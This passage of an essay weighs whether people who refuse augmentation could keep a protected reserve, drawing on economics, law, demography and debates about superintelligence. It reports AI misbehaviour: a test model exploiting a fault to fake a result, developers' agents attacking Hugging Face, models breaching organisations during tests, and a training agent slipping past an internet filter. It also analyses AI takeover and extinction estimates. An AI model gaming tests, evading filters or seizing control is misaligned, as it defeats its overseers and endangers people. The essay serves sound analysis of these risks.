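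The decline might also be pleasant at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines take over the last ones. The sister could refuse upgrades for years while earning more than ever, then quickly lose her livelihood.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their say in what happens. The paper compares this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate art than before and reach more people, yet have little influence in the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, because AI companies outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it worthwhile to maintain the supply chains they depend on. A reserve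 for unaugmented people could survive relative disempowerment, but absolute disempowerment would end it even if nobody crossed its border.

The argument is about AI systems, but it applies to any competitors who do the work better and don't need the sister's help, so augmented people would have the same effect.

### Would people let it happen?

A forum reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human wages will disappear but denies that humans must lose control of the economy. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from cheap new copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and voters could tax anything above that. Because humans would have the money, they would also decide which books and films are worth making.

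The reply makes a strong case against the idea that every human would lose power, but it concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital. It also guesses that if developers can make AI do what they intend, a world where a few people hold nearly all the power is far more likely than one where all humans lose it. If those few people are augmented and don't need the sister, she has no more influence than if machines had taken over completely.

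Losing influence need not be a disaster. Commenting on a forum post by Kulveit (2025) that presented *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of human power could be good overall. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that few people regret it. The comparison helps up to a point, since many aristocrats went on living well. But a duke's grandson could share in the new wealth by becoming a banker, while the sister's grandson could join the augmented only by giving up what the reserve was meant to protect.

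In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People form movements and counter-movements, and they often become more stubborn when pushed. He borrows a metaphor from Roland's history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

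He is right that a society would probably resist becoming irrelevant. But the resistance would need some power behind it, and a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers. The two positions are easier to reconcile if resistance works early but fails later. Unaugmented people would then get much better terms for a reserve while they still did most of the work than a century later.

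### Income, land and standing

A guaranteed income would let the sister stop competing. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec thought this could work because something like it already existed in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign workers there did the jobs that robots would do later, and oil paid for citizens' health care, education and undemanding government posts. He wrote that most citizens seemed happy simply to live their lives.

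Political scientists call countries that live on such income rentier states, and others treat them as a warning. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the unit of text a language model processes), lists Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as places where oil wealth has left most citizens in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies are better evidence of relative disempowerment, since their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Norway's example fits the paper's more persuasive advice, that governments should pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

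Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution shifts the problem rather than solving it. A government needs the cooperation of citizens whose taxes fund it, but if they live on its payments, they depend on the government instead. This dependence is more dangerous for someone with no other income. If a thief takes the sister's savings while she still has a job, she can live on her wages, but if she loses her pension when there is no work for her, she may starve.

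The pension also has to keep up with the price of land. Suppose incomes outside the reserve grow by 5 per cent a year, land prices grow with them, and the pension grows by 1 per cent. After a century the pension buys 2.7 times as many goods, if their prices hold steady, but land costs about 130 times as much. A house plot that once cost one year's pension would cost nearly 49 years' pension. A resident who owned her plot could become very rich by selling it, and if residents were willing to sell, the reserve could disappear in a generation. The founders could prevent this by putting the land in a trust so that no resident could sell it, which would give residents security but take away some of their freedom.

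Neither money nor land would give an unaugmented person status among the augmented. But a reserve where everyone is unaugmented would still need teachers, judges and midwives, and its best fiddler would still be the best anyone there could hear in person. Refusing augmentation would then mainly hurt people who compare themselves with the augmented people outside.

### A right to refuse

In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) defends a single right that would cover both the sister and her brother. He argues that if people have a right to live and to seek happiness, they need the freedom to act on it, and that this freedom is worth little without control over their own bodies. That control includes the right to change one's body and the right not to. The right Sandberg defends is negative, meaning that others must not interfere but need not help.

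He joins the two halves for a political reason. Support for a law that only protects people from unwanted technology depends on fear, which fades as the technology becomes familiar. If the law also protects people who want to change, it keeps their support, so the brother would have his own reason to defend his sister's refusal. This could work while both groups are large. Once nearly everyone has changed, though, the majority might protect its right to the next upgrade and forget why the law also protects refusal.

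Sandberg also thinks banning force isn't enough. He imagines an official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, many of whom have made their disability part of who they are. Even if the official couldn't compel anyone, he could still call those who refuse irresponsible and say they waste public funds. The sister could meet the same attitude at eighty, if she needed years of care for a dementia that a cheap implant would have prevented. Sandberg therefore wants legal protection against discrimination and a culture of tolerance. But such a law requires more of other people than a negative right does, and no plausible version would make a firm hire the sister if her brother could do a week of her bookkeeping in a minute.

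Consent law already supports people who refuse medical treatment. The Council of Europe's 1997 biomedicine convention requires a patient's free and informed consent before doctors intervene. But courts do let governments penalize refusal. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Czech rules that allowed fines for parents who refused standard childhood vaccinations and let nurseries turn their children away. The court relied on the need to protect public health, and a future government could try a similar argument if, say, unaugmented drivers caused nearly all the remaining road deaths.

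The most relevant international text is a Recommendation on neurotechnology, meaning devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system. The 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2025. It rejects both open and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology. At work, employees must actively opt in and may opt out at any time, and employers should consult them and make decisions jointly with them. Rules on enhancement should not worsen inequality or lead to discrimination.

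These provisions would protect the sister from a boss who ordered her to wear a headset. They would protect her much less from a boss who promotes whoever works fastest, although a generous reading of the ban on implicit coercion might cover that. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, and it covers the nervous system, so a gene therapy for longer life would probably fall outside it.

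Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to require the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data that a headset had recorded from the brain of Guido Girardi, a former senator. The amendment also mentions physical and mental integrity, which would help someone resist a forced implant. But the case was about who may keep a person's data, and nobody has yet used the amendment to establish that people may refuse augmentation without losing their place in society.

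### Children who did not choose

Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults, so it leaves out everyone born in the reserve. The sister chose to live there, but her six-year-old granddaughter didn't and is too young to choose anything else.

The US Supreme Court faced a milder version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three Amish fathers had refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, although the state required attendance until sixteen. The Court sided with the parents on grounds of religious freedom. It thought that one or two more years of school would add little for children who stayed Amish, and that those who left would take useful skills and work habits with them. Justice William Douglas objected that the children might want something different from their parents, and only one of the three children had testified.

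That reasoning would grow weaker with every generation of a reserve. A teenager who missed two years of high school in 1972 could make them up at night school, but one who left a reserve in its fifth century might find that nothing she had learned was useful outside.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, so parents shouldn't close off important choices before the child can make them. This counts against both a reserve that keeps its children ignorant of the outside world and parents outside who upgrade an infant. UNESCO's Recommendation similarly opposes using neurotechnology to boost the performance of healthy children. An unaugmented childhood usually leaves more open, since an adult can add an implant more easily than she can remove one she grew up with. The exception would be an upgrade that works only in infancy. In a world that followed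 Brennan's plan, growing up in the reserve would deprive the sister's granddaughter of something she could not get back at eighteen.

Political philosophers disagree about how much a right to leave can justify. Chandran Kukathas has argued that a community may live by almost any rules as long as its members are free to leave. Susan Moller Okin replied that those with the most reason to leave are often the least able to, such as girls whose community gives them little schooling and marries them off young. Okin's point applies strongly to the reserve, because a girl there can use her right to leave only if she knows what is outside, has money to start with and can find somewhere to live among people who will have little in common with her. The reserve could teach children about the outside in its schools and set aside a payment for each child at birth.

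A reserve could make staying a decision by asking everyone to choose at a fixed age. The Amish do this through adult baptism, usually in the late teens or early twenties, and many communities allow young people more freedom beforehand. The reserve could set the age at twenty-one, after a year outside. Young people would learn about cities and jobs that year but, for the reason Paul gives, not what it is like to be augmented. Someone who was sure at twenty-one might also feel differently at seventy, when an upgrade could save their life, so people would still need a right to leave at any time.

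A right to return would help a hesitant young adult most, because it makes leaving less final. It is easy to grant to someone whose implant can be removed. But if someone had half his brain replaced at twenty-one, the guardian has to either bend the limit to let him in or exile him for that decision. One compromise would guarantee return to anyone who had kept to reversible upgrades and let the residents decide about everyone else. Among the Amish, someone who leaves before baptism can usually visit freely, while a baptised member who leaves may face shunning but can normally come back after confessing.

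### How many would remain

Whether the reserve lasts depends on the number of births per woman, *b*, and the share of children who stay, *s*. About half of all children are girls, so each generation is roughly *b*/2 × *s* times the size of the one before, ignoring deaths in childhood. With two births per woman and 95 per cent of children staying, that factor is 0.95. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, the reserve would be at about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰) of its original size. If it began with the 18,000 people who would have satisfied Yudkowsky's test, it would then have about 6,500.

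The table starts from a million residents.

| Births per woman | Share who stay | Size of each generation relative to the last | Residents after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.95 | 358,000 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.80 | 11,500 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 0.71 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.90 | 122,000 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.20 | 38 million |

Low birth rates can shrink the reserve as much as departures can. A fall from 2 births per woman to 1.5 makes each generation a quarter smaller, a greater loss than if one child in five left, and many rich countries are already at or below 1.5. To keep its population steady, the reserve needs 2/*s* births per woman, where *s* is the share of children who stay. That is 2.1 births if 95 per cent stay and 4 if half do. The reserve might also have too few people to run a hospital or repair a pacemaker well before the last resident left.

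The formula is too pessimistic in some respects. It counts only people who leave before having children. If residents left at seventy to escape death, after raising their families, births wouldn't fall. The reserve could then last indefinitely as a place where people grew up and raised children, even if hardly anyone died there.

Families also differ in how likely their children are to stay, and children tend to take after their parents. Suppose that half the founding families keep 99 per cent of their children in each generation and the other half keep 91 per cent. The initial average is still 95 per cent, but after 20 generations 48 per cent of the original number would remain, because most of the later residents would descend from the families more inclined to stay.

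Newcomers could stop the decline. If the reserve loses 5 per cent of its people each generation but takes in 10,000 others, its population settles at 10,000 ÷ 0.05, or 200,000. The newcomers could be former members who return, or outsiders who want a simpler life and can have their upgrades removed. But the Shakers, an American religious community that practised celibacy, depended entirely on converts and adopted children, and their membership fell from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful now.

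### The Amish and uncontacted peoples

The Amish show that a group can reject much modern technology, live among people who use it and still grow. They number about 400,000, more than twice as many as in 2000. Amish women have around six children on average, and roughly 85 per cent of the children join the church as adults. The formula gives growth by a factor of about 2.5 per generation, close to the actual growth. With families that large, the Amish could keep up their numbers even if two in three children didn't join the church.

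The Amish have advantages that a reserve might lack. Their neighbours still buy their furniture and hire them to build barns, so an Amish carpenter who refuses a car still has useful work. They use modern hospitals. Their faith gives them a reason to stay that a preference for the old ways might not, and they are giving up cars and television, not a thousand extra years of life. Nobody knows how many young people would stay if those who left could expect to live for centuries.

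A reserve on fixed land also couldn't grow as the Amish have. At their present rate, the Amish would outnumber today's world population in less than 300 years. Land would run short long before then, so families would have to become smaller, and the share of children who stayed would matter much more than it does now.

Uncontacted peoples are a closer comparison for a guarded territory. India forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have driven away most visitors with arrows. Since the late 1980s, Brazil has generally avoided contact with isolated groups in the Amazon, after earlier contacts brought diseases that killed many people. Miners and loggers still enter protected forest illegally. A border therefore gives little safety unless someone enforces it, though this section assumes a guardian who does.

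These groups also provide their own food and need no pension, so they don't depend on outsiders in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. But isolation keeps their young people from learning what they could have instead. A reserve could probably retain more residents in the same way, by cutting them off from all outside news. This would take away the children's open future, because they couldn't choose whether to accept upgrades they had never heard of.

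### If everyone chooses to leave

Suppose the last resident of an unaugmented community leaves after 800 years, as freely as everyone who left before her. It isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong, since each person got what they wanted and nobody broke a promise. If people survive gradual change, those who left may have lost nothing.

Even so, the people who stayed longest could suffer. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do matters to us partly because we expect others to live on after us. An old woman who teaches the valley's songs would find it harder to care about them if no children were left to sing them. Posthumans might keep recordings, and some might love the songs, but they would be unlikely to sing them at a harvest. Future people would also lose an option. As long as the reserve exists, someone who regrets their upgrades has a community to return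 to, and a child can still grow up among people like the sister. Restarting such a community from records would be very hard.

Everyone could also leave freely and regret it. Jedlička uses the standard example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money. Suppose a village has 1,000 residents, each of whom wants to stay as long as at least 600 people remain. A false rumour that the school will close persuades 450 to leave. The other 550 then have good reason to follow, although before the rumour all 1,000 preferred to stay.

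## Would a powerful AI keep the promise, and should people accept its protection?

A guardian that broke its word could empty the whole reserve in an afternoon, a greater danger than the rumours that can empty a village even when its guardian does nothing wrong. Moravec doubted that his settlement would last, and the guardian Yudkowsky described in 2001 would have been only as good as the values its programmers managed to give it. Much of the later debate concerns a worse case, in which nobody builds a reliable guardian and an AI that has promised nothing takes control. Some writers think that even this AI would leave the sister alone, because sparing her would take almost none of its resources.

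### The price of sunlight

Suppose superintelligences surrounded the Sun with solar collectors to capture its whole output, a structure known as a Dyson shell. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, about 150 million kilometres, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with a radius *R* of about 6,400 kilometres, catches the light that falls on a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

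π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The superintelligences could leave a hole in the shell, keep the sister's valley in daylight and lose less than a billionth of their energy.

Yudkowsky answered this argument in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the institute he wrote for in 2001). The same share of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, comes to $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but that doesn't give him a reason to send it to you. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise wouldn't spare Earth's sunlight just because it would give up very little by doing so. It would also have to want to spare it.

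Humanity might be able to earn its sunlight through trade, but a superintelligence would gain from keeping the sister only if she produced more of what it valued than it could produce itself with her land and sunlight. Economists have long known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If Freedonia bakes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, it saves one hour of work in 26, and Sylvania saves five in 50. But the rule assumes that both countries will continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work did not always pay for their hay, and some were slaughtered for glue.

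Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault might spend $77 on something he cared about, but says the size of his fortune would have little to do with it. Likewise, the size of the Solar System has little to do with whether an AI would keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive with the resources of a single planet.

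The argument also assumes that some superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks companies will build such an AI because persistence is useful. In a 2024 test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault, started the program itself and made it output the answer. Yudkowsky thinks that if a company built an easygoing AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel, it would call that AI a failure and build another.

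This is a good reason to expect an AI to persist at a task, but a weaker reason to expect it to seek unlimited resources. A chess program pursues every small advantage in a game without ever trying to acquire resources outside it. Yudkowsky replies that training will probably leave an AI with a complicated mix of goals, and that it will keep seeking more energy if even one of them could always be served slightly better with more.

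### How little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, thinks it matters a great deal that an AI would give up so little by sparing people. In an online debate, he estimated that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from a delay, which he guessed would be about a month, because an AI that kept Earth habitable could not industrialise quite as fast. A trillionth of humanity's income is roughly $100 a year, and people devote far more than that to endangered species and to gods they don't believe in. An AI would need to resemble us only very slightly in this respect to be willing to spare people.

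In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considered an AI that had seized effectively all power and was acting against its developers' intentions. He thought it about 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and gave a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

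Training might give the AI a motive to keep the promise, if some concern for people survived in its goals. The AI might also spare people because it expects to meet aliens who would give it something in return, or because it suspects that its victory is a simulation run to see how it treats those it defeated.

A small motive to spare humans could fail if the AI was so impatient that a month's delay seemed a large loss, or if it was racing against other AIs. It might also never get round to such a minor task, as often happens in large human organisations. After allowing for these failures, for deaths during the takeover and for AIs that wanted to kill people, Greenblatt put the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. He expected about half of all living people to die.

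He called the notes low-effort and very speculative. The result depends heavily on the first figure. One commenter put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 15 per cent, which would reduce the 70 per cent to 12. The commenter also doubted that aliens would help, because they would have to regret losing humans in particular so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for it. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a by-product of industry.

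Competition might also weaken AIs' small concern for humans. If AIs design their own successors, those that use no resources on humans will have slightly more for growth. But an advantage of one part in a billion per generation would put them only 0.1 per cent ahead after a million generations. The danger is greater early on, when a delay of a few days could decide which AI wins. Christiano thinks such conflicts are the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, and he gave about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths.

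Even if the AI kept people alive, it might not give them a reserve. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but that keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. To save resources, an AI with a slight interest in humans could therefore boil the oceans and keep the sister in a shelter, or scan her brain and dispose of the rest of her. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person would object to it on reflection, but not if they agree to it, so the sister might die in a procedure that her brother would survive.

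### Concern of the right kind

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They answer the argument from slight concern in the book's online supplement, where *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* considers AIs that value humans for what they produce, such as art or the discovery of truths. People have valued chickens in this way for centuries, and hens are still the most efficient source of eggs. Valuing chickens for eggs and meat has led to factory farms and to birds whose breasts grow so heavy that some can't walk, and chickens get better treatment only when somebody cares about the chickens themselves.

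An AI that cared about people directly might still treat them badly because of its other preferences. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who love nature might still remove parasites and deadly mosquitoes if they could. An AI that was fond of humanity might likewise change the parts it disliked. If it wanted "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish until somebody wished for everyone's death. It might also enforce the values of the 2020s for ever, or steer each generation towards its own tastes. The residents of a reserve would find this steering very hard to detect, because each generation would think it had changed its own mind.

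Yudkowsky and Soares admit that engineers might one day be able to build an AI that does what people mean, and they don't claim to be completely certain of extinction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a doctor might save the friend but nobody would plan on it.

All these writers agree that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them, and that even a tiny amount of the right kind of concern could save them. They disagree about whether training is likely to leave an AI with that concern. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, so there are many ways for a mind to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly all of those ways would produce the wrong kind of concern. Humans, the only powerful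 minds observed so far, provide mixed evidence, since they have created both nature reserves and factory farms.

One contributor to a LessWrong exchange, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, suggests the answer depends on how the AI's motives work. If it cares only about how matter is finally arranged, it has no reason to favour the people using some of that matter now. But many humans also accept limits on how they may treat those who already exist. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total effect on welfare, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

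A limit of this kind seems easier to get right than a full understanding of human happiness, since an AI could respect it just by keeping away. That might save the sister from a single AI with no rivals. To be her guardian, the AI would also have to protect her from others and decide what counts as harm.

### Survival without power

Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that if AI development continues on its present course, the most likely result is "permanent disempowerment". Humanity would survive, perhaps very comfortably, but would never regain more than a tiny share of available resources. He estimated a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 2 per cent chance that humanity gets a significant share, and perhaps a 1 per cent chance of outcomes that badly distort what people want. That leaves about 77 per cent for permanent disempowerment.

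Nesov expects AIs trained on human writing to keep caring at least slightly about human welfare. He compares this to how most people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they would not want to see die out if saving it were safe and took few resources. He also thinks the survivors would live well. People mistreat farm animals for profit, but a superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no such reason to mistreat them. This argument is less reassuring if humans interest the AI for some other reason, as they interest Tegmark's zookeeper AI.

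Permanent disempowerment differs from the slow loss of influence through institutions, which could happen without a takeover, but either could leave humans with no say. The sister might hardly notice permanent disempowerment, because she wanted a valley and some neighbours, and even a tiny share of the Solar System would have room for both.

Her brother would lose much more. A given amount of matter can support only so much computing, so a fixed share for humanity would also limit how far its members could grow. Nesov says that people in this future could not reach the level of the strongest AIs. The brother could perhaps have his thousand years, but the later upgrades would have to fit within humanity's share. The outcome Nesov considers most likely is therefore fairly close to what the sister wanted, although no one would have asked her.

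### Keeping to set limits

Developers' own reports from 2026 give some evidence about whether they can make AI systems respect limits. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anadolu Agency, another developer, Anthropic, disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, OpenAI said that an agent in training had slipped past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. These failures are a strong reason not to make present systems guardians. They don't settle how a superintelligence would behave, because it might be built with better methods, and because developers could still discover these breaches and stop the systems responsible. A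 clean record wouldn't settle it either, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, an AI's good behaviour now shows little about what it would do with far more options.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful about design. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but thinks developers could aim for one that was "humble, cautious, and multilateral". Such a guardian would presumably hesitate and consult others before overruling the sister. Developers would still have to keep the AI humble as it became more capable and possibly redesigned itself.

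A reserve needs that reliability for centuries. If the guardian had a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, it would have about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 500 years without a failure. With a yearly risk of one in ten thousand, that chance would be about 95 per cent. The yearly risk might fall as the guardian built a record of reliability, but nobody could repeat the trial.

### A kind master

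Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people should not want an AI guardian even if it turns out to be perfectly kind. He starts from a remark Minsky made in 1970, that if we were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow objects to having an owner at all, while most people who write about the danger ask how to make sure the owner is friendly.

His argument comes from republicanism in the philosophical sense, particularly the work of Philip Pettit. On a common view of freedom, often called negative liberty, you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want. For Pettit, freedom depends on whether anybody could stop you. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party interfering to follow the interests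 of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. On this account, a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because he does as he likes only while the master lets him.

Laws interfere with people too, but Pettit thinks citizens can remain free under them if they can effectively contest what the government does. Sparrow takes this to mean that the government must listen to reasons, and that citizens must be able to stop it if its own reasons don't persuade them, as a last resort by overthrowing it. By assumption, the residents of a reserve could not overthrow a superintelligence. It might consult them about everything and carry out their wishes exactly, but it would do so because it chose to.

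Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" of freedom, which citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. Sparrow notes that looking into an AI's cameras is unlikely to reassure anyone. The sister would have good reason to please her guardian, as a dog tries to please whoever feeds it. She would also find it hard to make long-term plans if they all depended on the guardian's reaction.

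### Consent, rivals and limits

The sister might answer that she agreed to the arrangement, but her grandchildren never did. Sparrow allows that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks they would be giving up their freedom and should recognise that. Suppose the residents vote every twenty years on whether to keep the guardian. If it would leave after losing only because it chose to, they are still at its mercy. If something would force it to leave, they are safer, but that force protects them, not their earlier consent.

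Dividing the power among several guardians would prevent any one of them from acting on a whim. Moravec's robot companies were to police one another for this reason. But the people under their protection could still be unfree, as peasants were under barons who kept each other in check. Rivalry would help the sister only if she could take a complaint about one guardian to another that had the power and a reason to act on it. She would also have to hope that the guardians never made an agreement that harmed her.

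A more promising reply is to build a guardian that can never turn on people. Sparrow argues that it would not be enough for an AI to come into existence wanting to serve humanity and never wish to change, because it could still harm people if it wanted to. It would have to be unable to harm them, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a mind with hardwired desires would count as a real agent. A permanent limit could also preserve a mistake, since the AI's fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

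Sparrow's distinction between an AI that never wants to do harm and one that cannot want to is difficult to apply. In both cases, engineers have given a machine certain motives and tried to make them permanent. If people are free under an AI that cannot want to harm them, it is not obvious why they would be enslaved under one that never wants to, provided it is sufficiently reliable. His practical doubt is more persuasive. A guardian strong enough to defeat a hostile superintelligence would also be able to crush the reserve, so only its motives could restrain it.

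Another reply is that the guardian could be like a force of nature. An asteroid could kill the sister tomorrow, but it doesn't dominate her, because it has no will. If the guardian responded to the same act the same way every time, its rules might seem more like gravity than like a master's orders. Yudkowsky's Sysop was supposed to work rather like this, and such consistency is plausible when the act is an obvious attack. But someone has to judge whether a mother harms her sick child by refusing treatment, and a guardian that makes such judgements is no longer much like gravity.

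The comparison with a constitutional state is the hardest for Sparrow to answer. A modern government could send soldiers to the sister's house, and she could not stop them. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of citizens could always combine to dominate everyone else. If the mere capacity to interfere destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free. Republicans can reply that a group that might form is not yet an agent with power over anyone.

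They can also point out that a government's soldiers and clerks may refuse to obey it. An AI that did all their work would remove that protection, even if it kept the courts and elections.

Sparrow's argument therefore counts heavily against the claim that people in a reserve could be both safe and free, if Pettit is right about what freedom is. On the negative view of freedom, a guardian that left the sister alone would leave her free. The argument is much stronger before anyone builds a superintelligence than afterwards. Once several exist, the sister can't choose a world without them. If she refuses the guardian, the others will still have power over her, and she will have no protection from them.

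### The zoo

Some people object that a reserve would be a zoo. This objection is about dignity, and it can hold even if Sparrow's claim about domination is false. Suppose the residents had a switch that would reliably turn the guardian off. The guardian would no longer dominate them, but they would still live behind a fence while others decided the future of the Solar System. A medieval lord, by contrast, dominated his villagers, but nobody would have called their village a zoo.

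Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale to confine humanity to a "terrarium" when people could have filled the stars with love and laughter. Their objection is mainly about what the rest of the universe would lack. If the brother and others like him filled it, little of the objection would remain, although his sister's valley would be just as small. Schwitzgebel likewise suggests that some superintelligences might be our worthy descendants and preserve much of what matters in humanity.

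The objection about dignity depends on how the reserve works. Zoo animals can't leave, their keepers decide which of them breed, and visitors come to stare. A reserve could let people leave, let families make their own decisions and keep tourists out. A biologist might still feel humiliated if she spent thirty years on a problem that the guardian had solved before she was born, but in a world with superintelligence she could feel the same outside the reserve. Most people have never influenced the course of history, and few of them think this makes teaching children or running a farm undignified.

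The guardian's motive matters too. The sister could reasonably feel insulted if the guardian kept humans because they amused it, however kindly it treated her. If it protected her home because she had a right to live there, she would be more like a citizen of a small country whose large neighbour respects the border.

### Not building it

Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk that research will lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre more specifically proposes that humanity close the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people, and above all to superintelligence. Developers would instead build powerful, trustworthy tools that help people do what they already do well. They could build a program that designs drugs at a chemist's request, for example, but not a system that runs a drug company, chooses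 its own aims and outthinks the entire staff.

This would suit the sister well. She would not need a superintelligent guardian, because there would be no superintelligence to guard against. Somebody would still have to enforce the ban everywhere, and Yudkowsky, who also wants an international treaty, thinks one company that carried on could be enough to bring back the danger. But people would run the enforcing body, and other people could challenge its decisions in court or vote out its directors. Even an incompetent or unjust body could leave people freer, in Pettit's sense, than a perfect guardian would.

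The brother would have more to complain about. Tools might help surgeons improve implants and learn to replace damaged tissue, but probably more slowly than a superintelligence would. If a safe method of gradual replacement arrived in 2150 instead of 2050, almost everyone now alive would miss it. Nesov thinks that even a thousand-year delay would matter little over humanity's long future, so the main argument for hurrying concerns people who are alive today. He adds that these people could have their bodies frozen in the hope of later revival, and he takes the unpopularity of this option as a sign that few people hold the argument seriously. But people may reject freezing because they doubt that revival would work.

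Aguirre's proposal is about machines, but its reasoning might also apply to the brother. If his capacities grew 21,000-fold, he would be autonomous, general and far smarter than anyone in the valley. A rule that blocked machines but not him would still expose his sister to the same kind of power. Extending the rule to him would hold him to something like Moravec's "broad human bounds", but without the right to leave for space.

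The ban need not be permanent. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe themselves as technophiles who also want minds to go beyond humanity, but they say that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin that hope. They want to wait until people know how to make such minds safely. Nesov reckons that humanity would lose very little by waiting a century, but the brother would die before then unless the tools had made it possible to keep him alive.

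## Would augmented and unaugmented people be equals?

Suppose the brother does survive his thousand upgrades, and then wants the river in his sister's valley to cool his computers. Her descendants need it for drinking and fishing. One person might side with him because they think he matters more than her descendants do. Another might think everyone matters equally but he would benefit more from the water. Or he might have no better claim than her descendants but be strong enough to take the water anyway.

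Each of these claims can be true without the others, though they are easy to confuse. An elephant is stronger than a child, but few people think it has a higher moral status. A patient with a burst appendix has a greater interest in getting the surgeon's next hour than a patient with a sore knee, but the two have the same moral status.

### Is there anything above a person?

A being has moral status if its interests count morally in their own right. Most people think that a sheep has some moral status and a person has more. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that there is probably no moral status higher than a person's. Following Kant, he took a person to be a being that can reason about how to act, be accountable for its actions and hold others accountable for theirs. Buchanan treats this ability as a threshold, so a being that has it gains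 no further status by reasoning better. A brilliant judge and a slow-witted juror therefore have equal moral status. John Rawls had compared this kind of equality to that of the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however close they are to the edge.

After his upgrades, then, the brother would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". This conclusion follows only if status depends on having the ability, not on how much of it someone has, and if the upgrades give the brother only more of what he already had.

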